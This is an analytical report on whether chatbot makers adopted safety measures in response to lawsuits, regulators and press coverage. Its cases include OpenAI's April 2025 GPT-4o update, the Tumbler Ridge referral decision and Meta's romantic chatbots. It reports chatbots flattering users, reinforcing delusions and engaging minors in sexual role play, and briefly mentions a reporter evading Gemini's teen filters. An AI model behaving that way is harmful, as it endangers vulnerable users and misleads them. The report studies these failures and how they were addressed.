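Character.AI announced a model for teenagers in December 2024, three days after the Texas suit. A three-day window misses this announcement, so an analyst might widen the window to seven days. But that makes four matches about 17 times as likely to happen by chance. With 30-day windows, almost any announcement would match some lawsuit.

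Twelve events is far too low a count for OpenAI in 2026. Bernard and Hendrix list 13 complaints filed against the company on 13 and 14 October alone. Tech Justice Law, the advocacy group behind four of them, had already filed a dozen others with its partners. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

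But lawsuits also cluster, which reduces the number of days they cover. Thirteen complaints filed on two consecutive days produce a single four-day window. Even if 24 events fell at random, some of their seven-day windows would overlap. The windows would cover about 37 percent of the year instead of 46, and the 55 percent in the table would fall to about 34.

Announcements also cluster. OpenAI mentioned three projects on the day of the Raine suit, so counting them as three independent matches would exaggerate the evidence. If the eight announcements in the example came in four pairs, only two dates would have to match by chance to produce four matches. The chance of that is 5.2 percent, ten times the original figure.

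The calculation also requires a complete list of announcements, which press coverage does not provide. Suppose a company made 40 small safety changes in a year, all on random dates. About four would fall in the three-day windows. A reporter who wrote about those four and four others would have a list in which half the changes followed pressure, although pressure caused none of them. Any chronology that starts from well-known changes and looks for a lawsuit near each one has the same flaw.

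### Why a small probability leaves the cause open

Even with a complete list, the 0.5 percent would be the chance of so many matches if the dates were random, not the chance that the dates were random or that pressure had nothing to do with the safeguards. Rejecting coincidence means only that something connects the dates, and a company can create that connection just by choosing when to publish. Hearing and trial dates are public in advance, so a company can save a finished feature for the morning of a hearing or the week of a trial.

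A company that announces a safeguard on the day it is sued has had almost no time to do any work because of the suit, even though a same-day match looks the most striking. The timing does weaken one rival explanation, that the harm itself prompted both the lawsuit and the safeguard. If OpenAI had been responding only to Adam Raine's death in April, it would have had no reason to publish on the day the family's lawyers filed. The death could still explain why staff started work on a safeguard.

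Reporters often suggest that a particular event led to a safeguard change when the timing fits several events. On 7 April 2026, Google announced a redesigned crisis feature for its chatbot, Gemini. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* noted that a family had sued Google the month before over the death of a 36-year-old man, and that Google's post did not mention lawsuits. The connection is plausible, since Google had promised to improve Gemini's safeguards when the family sued. But a Los Angeles jury had also found Google's YouTube negligent in March, in a case about social media addiction, and a reporter could have linked the announcement to that verdict.

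Reporters' questions can also put pressure on companies before a story is published. In early August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on dozens of conversations in which ChatGPT had made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. According to Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats*, OpenAI had acknowledged failures of this kind on the Monday of that week, and Anthropic had announced new instructions for Claude on the Wednesday. Both came before the story. But Anthropic had also answered the *Journal*'s questions by then, and it is unclear whether it received them before or after writing the new instructions.

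Companies' disclosures and safeguards can also influence lawsuits. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 cited the company's recent admissions about an incident involving autonomous agents. The states also pointed out that some of its safeguards were easy to get around. A disclosure or weak safeguard that follows one lawsuit can therefore help bring about the next.

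### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Dated design documents would show whether a safeguard existed on paper before the pressure began, but few are public. Anthropic is the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts of its consumer chatbots, according to *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026), and its archive goes back to July 2024. The revisions are dated, as Willison noted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, so outsiders can find out roughly when a sentence reached users, though not when someone first proposed it. Companies keep the equivalent documents for classifiers, routing and training private. Some published documents are undated, including Anthropic's protocol for conversations about suicide. That protocol cites a post from December 2025, so it cannot be older than that in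 its current form.

Staffing and budgets are harder to change just for appearances, because they cost money. OpenAI hired a clinical psychiatrist for its safety team in March 2025, five months before the Raine suit. If spending on mental health rose steadily from then on, the suit probably changed little, but a jump in September would suggest that it mattered. The hire alone doesn't show that OpenAI was already planning to change the product, because the company might have wanted a psychiatrist only for research.

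Features that a company had built but not shipped would be especially informative. If engineers had finished parental controls in June and OpenAI released them only after the suit, the suit may have caused the release but not the work. No public record shows that this happened with parental controls, but there is a similar case in sycophancy testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that work on sycophancy tests was already underway when OpenAI released its April 2025 update, and that the company concluded it had to speed the work up after users complained.

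Comparing a sued company with its rivals could show how much would have changed without the lawsuit. A researcher would test the chatbots of the sued company and its rivals before and after the suit. If the share of appropriate replies rose by 30 percentage points at the sued company and by 20 at the others, the estimated effect of the suit would be 10 points.

Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London have already run part of such a test. They invented a user who showed signs of delusion and tried the persona on five models from four companies, 404 Media reported in April 2026. The five included GPT-4o, which OpenAI released before the Raine suit, and GPT-5.2, which it released afterwards. But the researchers tested only one model from each rival, so the results cannot show how much the rivals improved over the same period.

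A rival under no pressure would also be hard to find. Moore et al. (2026) describe a December 2025 letter in which 42 state attorneys general demanded that chatbot developers add safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies. Google has faced a suit over Gemini on school laptops, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) reports that the company has also been helping to write state chatbot laws while seeking exemptions for some of its main products. If a suit against OpenAI also makes Google act, comparing the two companies will understate the suit's effect.

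Anthropic faced fewer such lawsuits, but it differs from the other companies in ways that make it a poor comparison. It requires users to be at least 18, which excludes the age group at the centre of the Raine and Garcia cases. In June 2025 it reported that only 3 percent of conversations with Claude were emotional or therapeutic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Anthropic may have needed fewer new safeguards because it had less exposure to these harms. Some of its earlier precautions may also have helped it avoid lawsuits, in which case the low pressure on it would be partly a result of its safety measures.

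### Safeguards with no lawsuit just before them

The best-known counterexample is OpenAI's post of 4 August 2025, which introduced break reminders. In the post, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company had also worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on standards for judging long conversations. The Raine suit was filed 22 days later, so it cannot have prompted any of this.

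Press coverage could have influenced OpenAI's August post. In mid-June, Longreads (2025) recommended a *New York Times* investigation by Kashmir Hill into ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users, some of whom said it had reinforced delusional thinking. An OpenAI spokeswoman responded that the company was working to understand and reduce the problem, according to a copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database. Landymore wrote in *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users* that OpenAI had given news outlets the same statement for over a month before the post. Health professionals may also have had an influence. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin told Scientific American, in *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, that companies like OpenAI were starting to listen to them.

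The post also coincided with a new law. Illinois's governor signed limits on the use of AI in therapy on Friday 1 August, and the state announced them the following Monday, the day of OpenAI's post, in IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025). A chance calculation that included state laws would count this as a match. But OpenAI cannot have consulted 90 physicians over a weekend, and the law was about therapy services, not reminders to take a break. The June coverage is a more realistic cause, although OpenAI had hired its psychiatrist about three months before it, and users had been emailing Altman about strange conversations since March. Most likely, the work began for internal reasons and the press made it more urgent, but the public evidence does not show how much more.

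Anthropic made a similar change that week. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) described Claude's instructions in detail in May 2025. In them, Anthropic told the model to care about users' well-being and, in the last substantive paragraph, not to open with flattery. By 5 August, Anthropic had added several paragraphs after that one, according to its *Prompt di sistema di Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), an Italian-language page that reproduces the English instructions. In one, it told Claude to point out flaws in dubious theories. In another, it told Claude not to reinforce the beliefs of someone who might be experiencing mania or psychosis, and to share its concerns openly.

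So Anthropic added the wording at some point in those ten weeks, with no known lawsuit over Claude to prompt it. Hill's investigation came out during the same period, but it was about ChatGPT. When Hill and a colleague published another investigation that August, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour, told them that Anthropic was trying to discourage delusional spirals and had introduced a new system to address them, according to Longreads (2025). Anthropic also released a new model on 5 August (*Claude Opus 4.1*, 2025), and the release schedule may explain the date on the instructions. Bad publicity for a competitor could have influenced their content, but the evidence is circumstantial.

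Anthropic's later changes also came soon after outside events. Its December 2025 post described the crisis banner but gave no launch date. The post appeared in the same month as the attorneys general's letter and the month after seven new suits against OpenAI. In April 2026, Anthropic expanded Claude's child-safety instructions and added guidance on disordered eating when it released Claude Opus 4.7, according to a summary on daily.dev. Three weeks earlier, Common Sense Media (2026) had published an assessment of Claude based on accounts representing teenagers. The assessment praised Claude's safety features within conversations, so it put at most mild pressure on Anthropic to change them.

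One Anthropic safeguard from this period had no apparent connection to lawsuits or reports of harm to users. The company let Claude end abusive conversations as part of research into whether AI models have welfare that deserves protection, according to ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude's Well-Being*. Anthropic was acting on its own concerns, but the feature was mainly for the model's benefit, so it is weak evidence about how companies decide to protect people. Anthropic also runs safety tests because of commitments it made in advance. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes pre-release tests that followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the coming release was enough to trigger them.

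Google's clearest counterexample is its separate version of Gemini for teenagers. Common Sense Media had described it in *Gemini* (2024) by 8 August 2024, 75 days before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. Teenagers got extra safeguards and could not generate images. The reviewers credited Google with breaking new ground but warned that some risks remained. No chatbot lawsuit or investigation stands out as the trigger, although the much older general worry about children online is hard to rule out as a cause.

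It is less clear what led to Google's later protections for young users. The Atlantic's *Sexting with Gemini* (2025) describes how a reporter posing as a 13-year-old got around the teenage filters in the spring of 2025. That September, Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated the products "High Risk". Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* describes rules that stop its models from simulating romance with young users or claiming to be sentient. It also reports that an internal team ran more than 350 exercises in 2025 to find weaknesses across Google's AI products. Both that testing and the outside criticism could have led to the rules, and Google has not published the dates that would show which came first.

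Anthropic's sycophancy tests are the safeguard least likely to have resulted from outside pressure. They began before the company had a public chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also date the first evaluation to 2022, and they mention a researcher's 2021 warning about sycophantic models, so the idea was already circulating among specialists. Like Google's version of Gemini for teenagers, the tests predate the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Since late 2024, pressure on the industry has been so frequent that even a safeguard a company adopted on its own initiative would probably have a lawsuit, a letter or a critical report soon before or after it.

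## What the companies knew before they acted

Internal records sometimes show that staff proposed a safeguard, managers rejected it, and the company adopted it after a scandal. In these cases the company already had the idea, and the scandal probably persuaded managers to adopt it.

Outsiders have seen a few records of what the companies knew. Employees have talked to reporters, companies have published accounts of their own mistakes, and plaintiffs have obtained internal messages through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. None of these sources is neutral. Employees who talk to the press often opposed the decision they describe, companies choose what to admit, and plaintiffs' lawyers file the messages that help their case.

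The table gives the main dates for three cases at OpenAI and one at Meta. The first warning in each row is the earliest now public, but there may have been others before it.

| Case | First known internal warning | Decision | Public exposure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: April 2025 update to GPT-4o | April 2025, before launch | Launched 24–25 April 2025 | Users' complaints, from 25 April 2025 | Withdrawal began 28 April 2025 |
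| OpenAI: emotional dependence and delusions | 2020, about Replika; March 2025, about ChatGPT | Went back to the March version of GPT-4o, late April 2025 | *New York Times* investigation, June 2025 | New default model, August 2025; update for users in distress, 3 October 2025 |
| OpenAI: Tumbler Ridge | June 2025 | Banned the account without telling police, June 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Looser criteria for referrals, some months before February 2026; further commitments, 26 February 2026 |
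| Meta: romantic chatbots and minors | January 2024 | Reportedly rejected parental controls by March 2024 | Press investigations, April and August 2025 | Deleted chat rules, August 2025; announced parental controls, October 2025; announced a pause on teenagers' access, January 2026 |

### Early warnings at OpenAI

The oldest known warning at OpenAI came in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The companion app Replika was using OpenAI's language model, and some people who depended on the app wrote on forums that it helped them manage depression and suicidal feelings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at the app more closely. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found some of its answers disturbing. Staff then argued about Replika in memos and on Slack. Krueger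 and some colleagues thought it was risky to let the app use OpenAI's technology, while others said adults should be free to do what they wanted.

OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. The ban seems to have come from staff concerns, and no lawsuit is known to have prompted it. But it addressed sexual content, not Krueger's worry that people in distress were trusting a model OpenAI had not trained to give therapy. She told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

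OpenAI first studied its own users' emotional attachment in 2024, after it developed a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. Early outside testers of the voice thanked the chatbot more often than usual and told it they would miss it. That autumn, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The researchers were surprised to find that the voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

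This finding could mean that heavy use made people feel worse, or that people who already felt bad turned to ChatGPT more often. Either would have been worth knowing for a company that had come to treat the share of people returning each day or week as an important measure of success. OpenAI had the results in time to consider them that spring. A thread on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), dated 29 April, links to the published papers.

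In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said this had put the new behaviour "on our radar".

But OpenAI could not know how common such conversations were, because it was not yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. The company did test its models' answers to questions about suicide before launch, according to OpenAI's account of the April update. Those tests could not show how many people were in trouble or what happened to them over weeks of conversation.

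After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. It also estimated that 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million people. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused any of these problems, and some of these users would have been ill anyway. OpenAI already had staff searching conversations for misuse before it looked for signs of distress, so the delay probably had more to do with priorities than with technology.

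### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched its April update, which staff called HH, despite its testers' doubts. Engineers had narrowed many candidates down to the few that scored best on intelligence and safety tests, and HH was one of them. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to HH daily. The doubts came from the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone and found HH too eager to keep a conversation going and too lavish with praise.

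The employees and the company disagree about how specific the warning was. Three employees said the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing of the update, when some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the testers thought of the flattery as a problem of tone. A complaint about sycophancy would have been harder for managers to dismiss as a matter of taste than one about tone, because OpenAI had published rules telling its models not to be sycophantic.

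OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the company had not yet added its research on emotional reliance to the process. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former federal technology officials, points out that other researchers had published sycophancy tests that anyone could use. Some of these check whether a model changes its answer to agree with a user's opinion, so they might have missed HH's flattery, but they would have cost little money to run.

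OpenAI's decision to launch is easier to defend than the missing test. The newsletter Interconnects observed that developers often produce models that seem odd, that the cause can be very hard to find, and that relying on a qualitative judgment feels risky when there are perhaps hundreds of other signals to weigh. A company that held back every model someone found strange would hold back some good ones. But OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to the testers, and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results looked good.

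OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had probably made the model more flattering by weakening the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The Georgetown brief adds that OpenAI had lost many safety researchers over the previous year and had reportedly cut the time it spent on safety testing. But some of those researchers had worked on the long-term control of much more powerful AI, so their departure explains HH less well than the ratings and the missing test do.

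Users immediately complained about the latest version of ChatGPT and mocked its absurd flattery, and OpenAI quickly went back to a version from March that staff called GG. Altman, the chief executive, had just posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the improvements in maths, science and coding that had come with it.

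OpenAI withdrew HH without a lawsuit because its faults annoyed users, who were quick to complain. People are less likely to object to a chatbot's praise when it has persuaded them that they have made a great discovery. This may be why OpenAI corrected the laughable form of the problem in days but took months to address the dangerous form. *New York Times* reporters eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died.

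The internal record supports OpenAI's statement that some of its work on distress began before the Raine suit. In June 2025, two months before the family sued, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave colleagues a presentation on his team's work to make ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Afterwards, employees told him about the experiences of their own friends and relatives and offered to help. By then the company could draw on the MIT study, the emails and the failed update.

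### The account OpenAI banned but did not report

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT. The public learned of the ban on 20 February from the *Wall Street Journal*, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) followed within hours. OpenAI had contacted the Canadian police after the shooting but before the ban became public.

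OpenAI does not dispute the main events. In June 2025 its software flagged the account, staff reviewed it, and the company banned the user without telling the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the *Journal*'s report, adds that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the police. Company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, according to Mother Jones (2026).

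Who made that decision, and why, is in dispute. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the people suing OpenAI claim two employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Thirty complaints filed on 2 September 2026 went further, alleging that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, had overruled the safety team and that Altman had approved the outcome.

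One of those complaints made the allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something that a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes Kwon calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators and lawyers who handle referrals report to him, and that public relations played no part. There is fairly strong evidence that some staff wanted to call the police, but the claim that the company refused in order to protect its image remains an allegation.

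British Columbia's government sued on 21 September and made similar claims about the staff's recommendation. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the complaint draws on the *Journal*'s reporting and on whistleblowers, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

OpenAI's fullest explanation is a letter from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. Solomon had summoned the company's leaders to Ottawa on 24 February and said afterwards that they had presented no substantial new safety measures. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened to change the law if OpenAI did not act quickly. In the letter, written two days after the meeting, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, point distressed users to local support, and get better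 at detecting banned users who return. She wrote that the ministers had requested the police contacts. Chatbot companies have openly attributed few other safeguards to outside pressure.

The letter also describes a change OpenAI made before the scandal. O'Leary wrote that "several months ago" the company had worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to refine its criteria for calling the police. It had made them more flexible because a user might pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June to the police.

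If O'Leary is right, publicity about Tumbler Ridge cannot have caused the most important change, because OpenAI made it before anyone outside the company knew of the account. Other pressure might have caused it. "Several months" before February 2026 could mean the autumn of 2025, when OpenAI was facing the Raine suit and already rethinking when to contact the authorities about suicidal teenagers. O'Leary gave no exact date and did not explain what prompted the revision.

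When OpenAI loosened its criteria, it could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned for violence, but O'Leary did not mention any such review. If the new criteria were in force well before 10 February, a review might have led the company to give police Van Rootselaar's name in time for them to investigate. The review would have taken much less work than rechecking every user, because the company had already found these accounts and staff had read the conversations.

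After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders failed to detect. The company found the account only after her name became public.

Altman apologised to the town in April 2026. On 28 April OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), and seven families sued the next day. The post mostly explained existing practice, and its description of the referral criteria closely matched O'Leary's letter from two months earlier. Someone listing safeguards by date might still record it as a change made the day before a lawsuit.

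Outsiders may soon be able to judge the June decision for themselves. OpenAI has asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. It also tried to keep thousands of Van Rootselaar's messages sealed, but The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported on 5 December 2026 that a judge had ordered her chats made public. In Canada, OpenAI is contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Outsiders would need the chats to see how alarming her messages were, and the record of the staff's discussion to see how the company interpreted them.

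### Why a company might report few users

OpenAI had reasons unrelated to its reputation for setting a high threshold for reporting users to police. People tell chatbots about violent fantasies, fiction, fears and news stories, and most of these people will never hurt anyone. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a short summary of a *Journal* report, states that the company usually made 15 to 30 police referrals a year. Some staff wanted more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

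Raising that number is difficult because real threats are rare, which is also why classifiers produce so many false alarms. Suppose that in one year staff review 10,000 accounts that contain talk of violence, and that 10 of these users will go on to attack someone. If the reviewers recognise eight of the 10 and wrongly pick out 2 percent of the other 9,990, they will refer eight dangerous people and about 200 harmless ones to the police. The police would then investigate 25 harmless people for every dangerous one.

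Those investigations could themselves cause harm. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, OpenAI said that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families. The sociologist Mike Zajko said that police often lack the expertise to evaluate such material, some of which comes from people with mental health problems. He also warned that rules written in response to a horrific crime may fail to prevent the next one.

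Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued more broadly against lower thresholds in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He said a duty to report chatbot users would logically extend to email and text messages, since companies carry almost everything people write. He thought reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better in hindsight, but that OpenAI should be accountable for whether its process was sound and whether it followed it. He wanted companies to publish their criteria and how many referrals they make each year.

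These arguments are strongest against reporting everyone the software flags. People had already reviewed Van Rootselaar's account, and some of those who discussed it wanted to call the police. But their judgment is hard to assess because OpenAI has not published how often staff recommended a referral or how many of those users turned out to be harmless. If managers had turned down 30 such recommendations and 29 of the users never hurt anyone, the managers' caution would look more reasonable than it does from the Tumbler Ridge case alone.

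It is also uncertain whether a referral would have led the local police to act. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that they already knew Van Rootselaar was unstable and had been called to her home after she started a fire. However, OpenAI's later position weakens the defence of its old threshold. After consulting experts, and before the public had heard of the case, it adopted criteria that the June account would have met.

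### Meta's staff and the parental controls

The Meta documents come closest to showing that pressure caused a safeguard, because Meta's staff asked for parental controls long before the company promised them. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. The state obtained messages through discovery about the chatbots Meta was preparing at the time, and the messages became public on 26 January 2026.

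According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the earliest warning in the filing dates from January 2024. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to chatbots that would play minors in romances with adults. He did not think creating and marketing them was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that Meta should block them.

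In a February message, an employee reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers. According to notes of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and racier conversations for adults. In March two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. One said that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the AI off, but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. The same exchange mentioned work on romance chatbots that would be available to users under 18.

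Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, predicted the public pressure that followed. In an email to colleagues, he worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions, asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that, and referred to the "inevitable societal backlash". Meta kept to its plan despite his warning.

Meta replied that New Mexico was "cherry-picking" documents to give an inaccurate picture. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that even the state's selection showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage chatbots for romance. Reuters' account of the messages supports both claims. The filing contains nothing that Zuckerberg wrote. The evidence about parental controls is one employee's report of what other managers said Zuckerberg had decided, and a fuller set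 of messages might change its meaning.

In the statements that Reuters and Engadget published, Meta did not deny that Zuckerberg had turned down parental controls in 2024. It told Engadget that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AI characters on Instagram, and it pointed to the controls it had announced in October 2025 and to its recent pause (*Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*).

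In August 2025, Meta said that the passage in its chat rules about romantic conversations with children had been an error. If the March 2024 exchange is accurate, staff had been working on romantic chatbots for minors more than a year earlier, which makes a drafting mistake less likely.

Meta announced parental controls in October 2025, about 19 months after the employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected such controls. In between, the *Wall Street Journal* found Meta's chatbots engaging in sexual role play with users of all ages, and Meta faced the Reuters report, the Senate hearing and the FTC inquiry. Meta's safety staff had wanted the controls from the start, so the idea did not have to come from the press. The public evidence doesn't show how much each event mattered, but together they are the most plausible reason for the change. The product had also changed since early 2024, and Meta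 may have learned from how teenagers used it.

Meta may also have paused teenagers' access in January 2026 because it expected some of the messages to come out around the trial. It announced the pause on 23 January, three days before they became public, and it knew what the state had because it had handed the messages over itself.

New Mexico sued Meta over child safety a month before Sinha wrote his warning, but the suit did not stop the company from releasing the chatbots without the controls that staff wanted. The original suit was about social media, and Meta's leaders may not have seen its relevance to a new product. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). The verdict was about Meta's platforms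 in general and does not establish who made which decisions about the chatbots.

### Knowledge, measurement or the decision to act

Both companies had some knowledge of the danger before they acted, but the quality of that knowledge varied. OpenAI's staff knew by 2020 that vulnerable people could become attached to a chatbot. In March 2025 they did not know how many ChatGPT users were in trouble, and in April they had no sycophancy score to weigh against HH's good results. OpenAI relied on numbers when it approved the launch, so a score showing that HH was far more sycophantic than earlier versions might well have stopped it.

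The lack of data on psychological harm was also partly a decision. OpenAI chose to track how often people came back to ChatGPT from early 2023, but did not start searching conversations for distress until 2025. Until then, staff who suspected psychological harm had only emails and their own impressions, whereas those who suspected a drop in use could check the data.

At Meta, better measurement would probably have made less difference. The safety staff had identified the risk and proposed a specific remedy, and if their messages are accurate, the chief executive turned it down. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had found the right account and read the conversations. It could not know that the user would kill anyone, but some employees had read enough to want to call the police. The case did not meet OpenAI's threshold for doing so, which the company could change and later did.

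These cases make companies seem to ignore their staff more often than they do, because each became known after something went wrong. Suppose employees at a company raise 200 serious warnings in a year and managers act on 190. Every internal message that appears in a lawsuit could still come from the other 10, while the 190 would leave almost no public trace. OpenAI's 2021 ban on adult content is one of the few publicly known cases of a company acting on a warning, and outsiders know about it only because former employees described it to reporters investigating later failures.

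In these cases, then, the most common problem was that companies had not decided to act on what they knew, or to find out more. Outside pressure can therefore give them a reason to act as well as new information. The *New York Times* may have told OpenAI about individual users the company had not identified. Reuters reported little that Meta's safety staff had not been saying since early 2024, but its reporting made ignoring them much riskier for the company.

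## Studies across many AI incidents and other industries

Most of the cases so far became known because someone sued, leaked documents or investigated, so they cannot show how companies usually respond when an AI system causes harm. Several research groups have looked for a general pattern by counting responses across hundreds or thousands of incidents. These include car crashes, wrongful arrests and cuts to welfare benefits as well as incidents involving chatbots.

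### Responses in incident databases

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, used the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies that volunteers compile mainly from press reports. They took all 1,060 complete entries from before December 2024 and, after studying a sample of 200, sorted the responses into ten kinds. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to identify which kinds of response, if any, appeared in each incident's summary and linked articles. An incident could have more than one kind.

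| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| Legal action | 176 | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11.4% |
| Fine, prosecution, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 10.8% |
| Change to the AI's design or development | 112 | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7.5% |
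| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |
| Withdrawal of a product or feature | 47 | 4.4% |

Companies issued statements almost five times as often as they made design changes, and many of the statements included no promises. The count of statements includes both Air Canada saying it would update a chatbot that had misinformed a customer and Tesla answering a lawsuit over a crash by publishing vehicle logs that suggested the driver was at fault.

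Xiao and colleagues found that legal cases were far more likely to have concrete consequences when regulators brought them than when private parties did. But regulators started only 23 of the 176 legal actions, and they may pick the cases they expect to win.

The share of harms that companies fix could be well above or below one in ten, because an incident enters the repository only if somebody publicises it, and a fix counts only if somebody reports it. Suppose 100 faults in a company's chatbot harm users. The company fixes 60 of them without telling anyone. Reporters write about 10 of the other 40, and the company announces a fix for one of those 10. A researcher would record 10 incidents and one design change, a rate of 10 percent, although the company had fixed 61 faults. The researcher would record the same rate if the company had ignored the first 60 faults and nobody had reported them.

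Press reports therefore miss both careful companies and negligent ones. They are especially unhelpful for judging whether companies act only under pressure, because they omit incidents that got no publicity.

The data also stop too early to include some slow responses. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI is among the 1,060 incidents, but she filed it only weeks before the cut-off. The company ended open-ended chat for minors a year later.

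The model's mistakes matter most for the rarest responses. When three people checked a sample of 200 incidents, the model agreed with them 87 percent of the time on what the response was and 79 percent on who made it. If it wrongly detected a withdrawal in 2 percent of the incidents that had none, those errors would account for about 20 of the 47 withdrawals.

In their own reading, the researchers judged that 671 incidents, or 63 percent, had led to something more tangible than words, such as a refund, a redesign, a staffing change or an investigation with consequences. The model identified penalties or compensation in 15 percent of incidents and reforms in 28 percent, or at most 43 percent combined. Investigations may explain the gap, but the model may also have missed some real changes.

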